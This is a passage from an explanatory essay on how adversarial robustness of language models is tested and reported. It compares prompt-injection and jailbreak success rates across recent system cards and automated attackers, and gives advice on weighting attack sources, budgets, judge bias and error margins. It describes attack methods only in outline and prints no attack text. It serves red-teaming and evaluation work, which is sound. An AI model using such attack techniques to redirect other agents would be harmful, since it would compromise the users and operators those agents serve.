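| Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |

Luna looks slightly more robust than Sol against GPT-Red, but more than twice as vulnerable to Gray Swan's attacks. The smaller models may have learned to resist GPT-Red's style without learning to recognise other injections as well as Sol did. Or they may sometimes fail to carry out the more complicated actions that GPT-Red tries to make them perform. The differences in the first row are small, so they may not mean much, and they don't predict the large differences in the second row.

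### GPT-6 Astra and held-out attackers

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the next-generation Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests. The table's failure rates against GPT-Red are 100% minus the defender success rates OpenAI published.

| Attack success | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol's rate ÷ Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18 |
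| Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3.2 |

Astra's training again used an automated attacker like GPT-Red. The improvement carried over to the outside attacks but was much smaller there than against GPT-Red.

The different attempt counts probably don't explain this. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, rates of 27.0% and 8.5% within 15 attempts would mean 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt. Sol's rate would then be 3.5 times Astra's, still far less than 18 times. This conversion is only rough. For Sol's single-attempt rate of 3.1% in Anthropic's test, it gives 38% within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

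OpenAI also reports the Gray Swan result for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so some of the improvement may come from those safeguards rather than from the model's training.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests now check more directly for overfitting to the training attacker. Half of the prompts in each fixed test come from a held-out attacker, which OpenAI did not use to generate training data. Astra had high refusal rates overall, but the scores on the two halves are more useful separately, because a model that refused 100% of the familiar attacker's prompts and 90% of the held-out attacker's would still score 95% overall.

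The comparison with older models is unfair even with a held-out attacker, because the attackers wrote the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it therefore expects lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The test can show whether Astra resists an unfamiliar attacker, but it probably exaggerates Astra's improvement.

Astra also did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers that could revise their approach over several turns. OpenAI held these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the training attackers. In the corresponding test in July, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5. Astra's result is good evidence that its robustness extends beyond the attackers it trained on. How far the result shows it extends depends on how different the attackers are, because two attackers built from the same model may attack in many of the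 same ways even if only one was used in training.

### Source models and saturated benchmarks

Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's Gray Swan results are not directly comparable with those of the other models. Participants had attacked Gemini in the competition that supplied the benchmark, which puts it at the same disadvantage as the source model of a filtered dataset.

Anthropic and other developers also helped build the Gray Swan benchmark, so its value as an outside test depends on whether they keep its attacks out of training.

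The benchmark replaced Agent Red Teaming, which Anthropic retired because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, leaving little room to measure progress. OpenAI dropped two prompt injection tests from the Astra card for the same reason.

Models did worse on Gray Swan's tests not long ago. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks in one Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on a single attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts. New attacks can help show whether a later near-perfect score reflects more than training on known attacks, but changing the benchmark also makes progress harder to track.

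Developers have started to report repeated attempts more consistently. In early 2026, VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card had no figures comparable to those from an independent test of GPT-5.2, in which jailbreak success rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in multi-turn conversations. The Astra card gives success rates within 1, 10 and 15 attempts, as Anthropic's card does. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and their system card also has a separate section on prompt injection, as Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows.

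### Shade and the change of target

Anthropic also tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers. For the coding tests, Shade was first tuned on earlier models in 40 scenarios, then used against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. Tuning on the same scenarios gives Shade an unusual advantage, but it may also be less suited to a new model than to the earlier ones.

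The table shows results from this test and three others in the same system card. All the models used extended thinking and had no additional safeguards.

| Attack success | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shade, coding, per attempt | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.31% | 0.45% |
| Shade, computer use, per attempt | 7.14% | 0.54% | 2.25% | 0.82% |
| Browser use, per attempt | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0.93% | 29.7% |
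| Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 2.6% |

In the coding test, Shade succeeded about 12.6 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't name the earlier models on which Shade was tuned. If Opus 4.8 was one of them, it was at a disadvantage, which could explain part of the gap. Otherwise, both models faced a transferred attacker and the comparison is fairer.

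In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, attacks worked 5.7 times as often on their source model as on other models, which gives a rough idea of how large that disadvantage could be. If Shade became less effective by the same factor when moved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, it would succeed on 7.03 ÷ 5.7 = 1.2% of attempts even if the two models were equally robust. The measured rate was 0.56%, so under that assumption Opus 5 would be only about twice as robust as Opus 4.8, rather than 12.6 times.

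The real loss from transfer is probably smaller, because Jain and colleagues replayed unchanged attacks on models from different developers, while Shade can write new attacks and the two Opus models are related. If moving to Opus 5 only halved Shade's success rate, a model as robust as the other Opus model would fail on 3.5% of attempts, and Opus 5 would still be about six times as robust as that.

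The ratio between the two models' attack rates also varies widely across the other tests. Gray Swan's attacks broke Opus 4.8 about 2.8 times as often as Opus 5, while the ratio was 8.5 in the browser test and 13 in the computer-use test. For computer use, Anthropic says it tuned Shade directly on the test cases and doesn't mention transferring attacks from earlier models. If it tuned the attacker separately for each target, transfer can't explain the large difference in that test. But the test had only 14 scenarios, and all the successful attacks on Opus 5 came from one of them.

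Shade's coding attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 less than a twentieth as often as against Opus 4.8, but Gray Swan's attacks succeeded slightly more often against Sonnet 5. The tests cover different tasks, so Sonnet 5 may be better at resisting attacks in coding. The results would look the same if Shade's attacks were especially well suited to Opus 4.8, or if Anthropic had trained Sonnet 5 on attacks similar to Shade's.

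The improvement also looks smaller when measured by the number of scenarios with a successful attack than by the share of attempts that succeeded. Shade broke Opus 4.8 at least once in 23 of the 40 coding scenarios and Opus 5 in 13. Opus 5 failed far less often, but a persistent attacker could still break it in about a third of the scenarios.

Mythos 5 is an example of how much a result can change between tests. When Anthropic introduced the model, it reported the lowest attack success rate yet on one of Gray Swan's benchmarks. In the later browser test, professional red-teamers succeeded on 29.7% of their attempts against it. That test used 129 environments that had not appeared in training, chosen so that the model would always see the attack. No attack succeeded when Anthropic turned on its strongest safeguards, which inspect incoming material and block dangerous actions. These safeguards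 protect users without changing how easily the model itself can be misled.

For earlier models, Anthropic also reported a live bug bounty in which people attacked the newest model directly. It was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the system card. The bounty would help show how much of Shade's low success rate comes from using an attacker tuned on older models.

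## How should an adversarial test set be built, scored and reported?

A tester who wants to find one model's weaknesses needs different attacks from a tester who wants to rank ten models. Carlini and colleagues argue more generally that a test's purpose should determine its method. A spam filter whose attackers can't see inside it should be tested differently from a self-driving car's vision system, where the worst case matters most.

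### Matching the attacks to the purpose

Developers who want to find flaws before release should attack the model itself, adaptively, with as many different attackers as they can run. This makes comparisons with other models unfair, but finding flaws doesn't require a comparison. The useful result is a list of distinct failures rather than a rate.

The target can help to find attacks. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) let either the target or a separate model explain why an attack had failed, and either one write the next attack. The target was better at explaining failures, and the separate model was better at writing attacks. Combined in those roles, they succeeded 63.2% of the time on a benchmark of agent tasks, a much higher rate than the comparison methods achieved.

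A robustness ranking should use attacks that favour none of the ranked models. The tester can take attacks generated by models outside the ranking and run them unchanged on every ranked model, or run a new adaptive search against each model with the same attacker and the same effort. The first method may miss weaknesses specific to one model, and the second method's results depend on how well the attacker suits each model. If the two methods put a pair of models in opposite orders, the tester should rank those models as tied.

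To compare versions of one model, a developer needs a fixed test set, so that only the model changes. Attacks from other models are a better choice for this set than the attacks that broke the old version, which are usually the ones available but would make the new version look more robust than it is. The developer should also run a new search for attacks against both versions, which requires keeping the old one available.

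To estimate risk in use, testers have to specify what real attackers will try. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, propose a threat model with three parts: the range of attackers' goals, what counts as success, and the conditions attackers work under, such as their resources and access. An attack success rate then estimates a defined quantity. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity, just as two-year survival on one drug can't be compared with three-year survival on another.

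The test prompts also have to match the goals. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published collection of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, including ten meant to break OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that answering only one of the ten would clearly break the policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answers those nine isn't necessarily unsafe.

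### Pooling attacks from several models

Suppose a tester collects 1,000 attacks on the three classifiers in the invented matrix: 50 made on A, 250 on B and 700 on C. The pool from the injection competition was similarly dominated by weak models. A fails on 60% of the attacks made on A, 10% of those made on B and 2% of those made on C. In total, A fails on 30 + 25 + 14 = 69 attacks, or 6.9%. The table compares this simple count with two other ways of scoring.

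| Failure rate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attack counts equally | 6.9% | 33.0% | 67.5% |
| Every source counts equally | 24.0% | 46.7% | 66.7% |
| Own attacks left out, other sources count equally | 6.0% | 37.5% | 65.0% |

The order is the same each time, but A's failure rate varies by a factor of four.

When every attack counts equally, A does well because 700 of the attacks are of the kind it resists best. 6.9% would be an accurate estimate of risk if real attackers used this mix. But attackers who noticed that the attacks made on A work 60% of the time would soon switch to those.

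Giving every source equal weight prevents a source from counting more because it supplied more attacks, but the score still depends on which models the tester chose as sources. If the tester adds a near-copy of B whose attacks work exactly like B's, B's failure rate rises from 46.7% to 51.3% and A's falls from 24.0% to 20.5%, although neither model has changed. Weighting model families equally, rather than individual models, reduces this problem.

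Leaving out the attacks made on each model when scoring that model is less fair than it looks, because each model then faces a different test. Attacks made on A are the strongest, with an average success rate of 62% over the three targets, compared with 45% for those made on B and 31% for those made on C. A is the only model not tested on these strongest attacks, and it ranks as the most robust by this measure.

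Excluding each model's own attacks from its test can create a gap in scores between equally robust models. Suppose attacks made on X succeed 60% of the time on any other model, while attacks made on Y or Z succeed 30% of the time. X is tested only on attacks from Y and Z, so it fails 30% of the time. Y and Z are each tested on attacks from X and from each other, so they fail 45% of the time. X looks 15 points better only because it isn't tested on its own stronger attacks.

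The tester can avoid this by comparing each pair of models only on attacks from third models. X, Y and Z then tie, as they should. In the original matrix, the comparisons are:

| Pair | Attacks made on | Failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | 2% and 20% |
| A and C | B | 10% and 60% |
| B and C | A | 55% and 70% |

With three models, each comparison depends on a single source, whereas with ten it can use eight. The method also gives no overall failure rate, and the gaps aren't additive: A leads B by 18 points and B leads C by 15, yet A leads C by 50. The results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A third model that is closely related to one of the pair isn't neutral. For ranking models, this is still the best of the four methods if there are enough unrelated sources. For estimating risk, the weights should reflect the attacks that people are likely to use.

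### Choosing sources, attackers and budgets

A full source-target matrix lets readers apply their own weights and see how much each model's own attacks affect its score, but it takes more runs. If ten models each supply 100 attacks, testing every model on every attack takes 10,000 runs, compared with 1,000 for a single outside set of 100.

A tester who keeps only successful attacks should rerun them on their source model to get the diagonal scores, as the organisers of the injection competition did.

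Drawing attacks from several model families makes it less likely that one family's peculiarities determine the score, but only if the families produce different attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn that running many nearly identical attacks adds little, so ten attackers built from one model may be less useful than three unrelated ones.

The attackers should be at least as capable as the target because of the capability gap that Panfilov and colleagues measured, but the most capable attackers are the most expensive to run.

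A capable attacker can still fail because the tester runs it incorrectly. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test for this in image classifiers. For each image, the test replaces the classifier's last layer with a new one, trained to put slightly altered versions of the image in one class and versions at the edge of the allowed range in another. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every version at the edge is an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attack the developers had used failed this test.

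An attack that passes this test may still be too weak for the original classifier, but if it fails, its result is unreliable. The closest equivalent for language models is to run the attacker on a model known to be breakable.

Attack budgets also have to be equal. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%, but the new method had 392 attempts per request and the older one had a single attempt. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

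They also tested whether repetition alone could succeed, by sending 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with a setting that makes its answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of this model had reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a new attack should clearly beat plain repetition before anyone credits its design.

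Dingeto and Leeney (2026) separated the effect of repeating an attack from the effect of revising it using feedback. Their benchmark, *AgentRedBench*, from the company StackOne, plants instructions in services that an agent reads, such as email. Retrying the same attack raised the success rate by 13.6 points over a single attempt, and letting the attacker revise it added another 8.3 points. The second figure is uncertain, with an interval from −4 to +21 points.

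Testers can equalise either the number of attempts or the amount of computing across attacks, but usually not both, because an attempt can take much more computing in one attack than in another. In experiments by Ehghaghi and colleagues, each step of the gradient attack tried 128 candidate changes on the target, while each step of the template attack tried a single prompt. Reaching 50% success on Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, took about 20 times as much computing with the gradient attack as with the template attack.

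Testing a defence against attackers held out of its training shows whether it works beyond the attacks it was trained on. Dingeto and Leeney trained a filter on attacks written by two Claude models. It missed 0.8% of new attacks by those two models, 10.0% of attacks by a Gemini model and 14.5% of attacks by a GPT model. The new Claude attacks were in services absent from the filter's training data, so unfamiliar services can't explain its higher miss rates on the Gemini and GPT attacks. However, the developer can't use a held-out attacker to improve the defence.

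To keep developers from training on the test, Dingeto and Leeney keep their 215 scenarios secret, have the attacker write new attacks for each run, and normally give people who submit a model only the totals. Outsiders therefore can't check individual verdicts and must trust the organisers and the judge.

### When the judge is also the attacker or the target

In many tests a language model decides whether each attack worked, and it is often the same model that wrote the attack. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, provide a recent example. They tested how well 11 language models write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring answers. Every question was impossible to answer from the evidence supplied, so an honest answer had to acknowledge this. Each test went as follows:

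1. The target model wrote a rubric for the question.
2. Claude Opus 5, the attacker, read the rubric and wrote an answer meant to score well on it.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored this answer and a prepared honest answer using the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5, now acting as the verifier, checked whether the attacker's answer broke a list of rules about which claims the evidence allowed.

An attack succeeded if its answer broke the rules and scored at least as high as the honest one. Opus 5 was also a target, so in one part of the experiment it wrote the rubric, attacked it and checked the result. It had the lowest failure rate of the 11 models, at 8% on the main set of 150 questions and 36% on a selected set of 45 hard ones.

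Qin and colleagues checked whether this was because Opus 5 had generated weaker attacks against itself. With GPT-5.5 as the attacker, the number of successful attacks on the hard set fell only from 16 to 15 out of 45. They then kept GPT-5.5's attacks and changed only the verifier.

| Verifier | Successful attacks on Opus 5's rubrics |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 (33%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 (67%) |
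| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 45 (76%) |

Changing the verifier more than doubled the failure rate, whereas changing the attacker had almost no effect. This doesn't show that Opus 5 favours itself, because it was checking GPT-5.5's answers without seeing the rubrics. It may apply the rules less strictly to every model. If so, all 11 failure rates would rise under another verifier and the ranking might stay the same, but Qin and colleagues didn't repeat the ranking.

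To test for self-preference, Opus 5 and another verifier would both need to check attacks by Opus 5 and by GPT-5.5. If Opus 5 were just lenient, it would find fewer violations than the other verifier by about the same margin for both attackers. A different margin on its own attacks would suggest bias.

In *AgentRedBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 is the attacker, the judge and one of eight targets. The 215 scenarios were also selected because Haiku had failed them at least once. Dingeto and Leeney acknowledge that this inflates the failure rates but still rely on the models' ranking. Selecting on one model's failures can change the ranking too, as it can with filtered datasets. The 47-point gap between Haiku (79.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (32.1%) is probably partly due to this selection.

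To check the judge, Dingeto and Leeney had GPT-5.4 grade 178 attempts in which Haiku had been the attacker, target and judge. The two models agreed on whether an attack had caused at least partial harm in 92.1% of attempts. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, only GPT-5.4 marked the attack as harmful. Dingeto and Leeney reasonably conclude that Haiku's judging doesn't inflate the attack success rate. They also call this the opposite of self-preference, but whether it is depends on which role the judge would favour. A judge that favours itself as the attacker would report too many successes, while one that favours itself as the target would report too few. Haiku marked 92 attempts as harmful and GPT-5.4 marked 100, so the result is compatible with Haiku being slightly lenient to itself as a target. To settle this, GPT-5.4 would also have to grade attacks on other targets.

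### Do models favour their own answers?

Researchers have measured self-preference directly, though mostly in judging the quality of ordinary answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and calculated

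self-preference ratio = how often the judge wrongly passes its own answers ÷ how often it wrongly passes answers by unrelated models

On a coding benchmark, most of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. But GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time, so a high ratio can come from rare mistakes. On an instruction-following benchmark, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

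Other results vary by judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), also on medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, some weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text in the data it analysed, and describes the effect across the literature as real but small and uneven.

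Some apparent self-preference is leniency toward all answers. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety, Gemini scored its own answers about 1 point higher than GPT-5 and Claude did, but its average over all answers was also 0.7 points above the other two judges' average. Gemini therefore favored its own answers by roughly 0.3 points beyond its general leniency, or somewhat more, because the 0.7-point gap includes those answers.

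*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, makes this adjustment for every judge by splitting each score into three parts:

score = quality of the answering model + leniency of the judge + remainder

A high remainder when a judge scores its own family suggests bias. Llama 4 Maverick was a lenient judge, but its remainder for its own family was slightly negative, and it ranked itself last of 25 models. The study found no material self-preference, but *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, made a similar adjustment and found that judges were modestly lenient towards their own families.

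The tester therefore can't assume that a shared judge is biased, or in which direction. Using a judge from another family, or a panel of judges, is a sensible precaution. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

### Judges that make different mistakes on different models

An unrelated judge can still distort a comparison if it makes different mistakes on different targets. Let h be the share of successful attacks that it recognises and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

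measured rate = h × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both fail 50% of the time. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet it reports failure rates of 46% and 60%. Those figures imply h = 76% and f = 16% for one system, and h = 90% and f = 30% for the other. If people check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each target, the tester can estimate h and f and correct the rate:

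true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (h − f)

This recovers 50% for both systems. The correction becomes unreliable when h and f are close, because the judge then barely distinguishes success from failure.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels of replies to attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance. They were sometimes wrong even when they nearly all agreed. One attack tries thousands of variations until a judge flags a reply. It looked strongest in one comparison but became the weakest after correction for false alarms.

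These results exaggerate how bad the judges are overall, because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which leaves out most of the easy refusals. The four judges were also specialised classifiers, some several years old, and today's leading models may do better. Still, flagged replies determine an attack success rate. A tester should also have people check some unflagged replies, since checking only the flagged ones can't show how many successful attacks the judge missed.

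### How uncertain is the score?

Attacks from one source aren't independent, as the injection competition showed, so the usual margin of error is too narrow. A standard formula shows by how much. If there are n attacks in total and m from each source, the number of independent attacks they are worth is about

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar the results of attacks from the same source are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different sources, and 1 if all attacks from a source succeed or fail together. The table assumes a measured success rate of 30% on 300 attacks and a ρ of 0.1.

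| Sources | Attacks from each | Worth in independent attacks | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 28 | ±17 points |
| 10 | 30 | 77 | ±10 points |
| 30 | 10 | 158 | ±7 points |

If all 300 attacks were independent, the margin would be ±5 points. Adding sources therefore helps much more than collecting more attacks from the same ones. A tester with many sources can calculate an interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing whole sources at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score each time. This works badly with only three sources, so it is better to show their results separately. A tester needs the wider margin only to make claims about attacks in general, not to describe these 300.

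Qin and colleagues used this method with questions in place of sources. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard questions, and attacks succeeded against 63.3% of the 270 rubrics, with an interval of 53.7% to 73.0%. Treating the 270 results as independent would have given an interval of about 58% to 69%, which is too narrow.

The repeated runs also showed that a single run can be unreliable. For 27 of the 45 questions, attacks succeeded against some of Opus 4.8's rubrics and failed against others. Haiku 4.5's failure rate on these questions fell from 98% to 82% when the same model wrote new rubrics. The questions were in the hard set because at least two of three reference models had failed them. If Haiku was one of the three, the selection favored questions it had failed, some of them by chance, which inflated its original failure rate.

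### A checklist for reports

Leaving out a few cases can change a score. Dingeto and Leeney write in one place that they exclude cases where the attacker failed to produce a valid attack, and in another that they count them as failed attacks. Sonnet 4.6 had 14 such cases out of 215, so its failure rate is 32.1% if they are included and 34.3% if they are excluded.

No checklist can guarantee a sound test, and Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to follow theirs mechanically. But a reader can't interpret a robustness score without knowing:

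- what the test is for, and which real attackers it is meant to represent
- which models or people wrote the attacks, and which models they tuned or selected them on
- whether any attacker or source is the target, a close relative of it, or part of its training
- how many attacks the tester discarded, and why
- whether the rate counts attempts, requests or scenarios, and how it treats refusals and missing attacks
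- how many attempts and how much computing the attacker had, and what feedback it received
- how often the attacks work again on their source
- the success rate for each source and target, and the weights behind any overall score
- which model judged the results, and how often it disagreed with people on each target
- the exact version of each model, the date, and which safeguards were on
- how well the target performs on ordinary tasks, and how often it refuses harmless requests
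- the margin of error, and whether it allows for similar attacks from the same source
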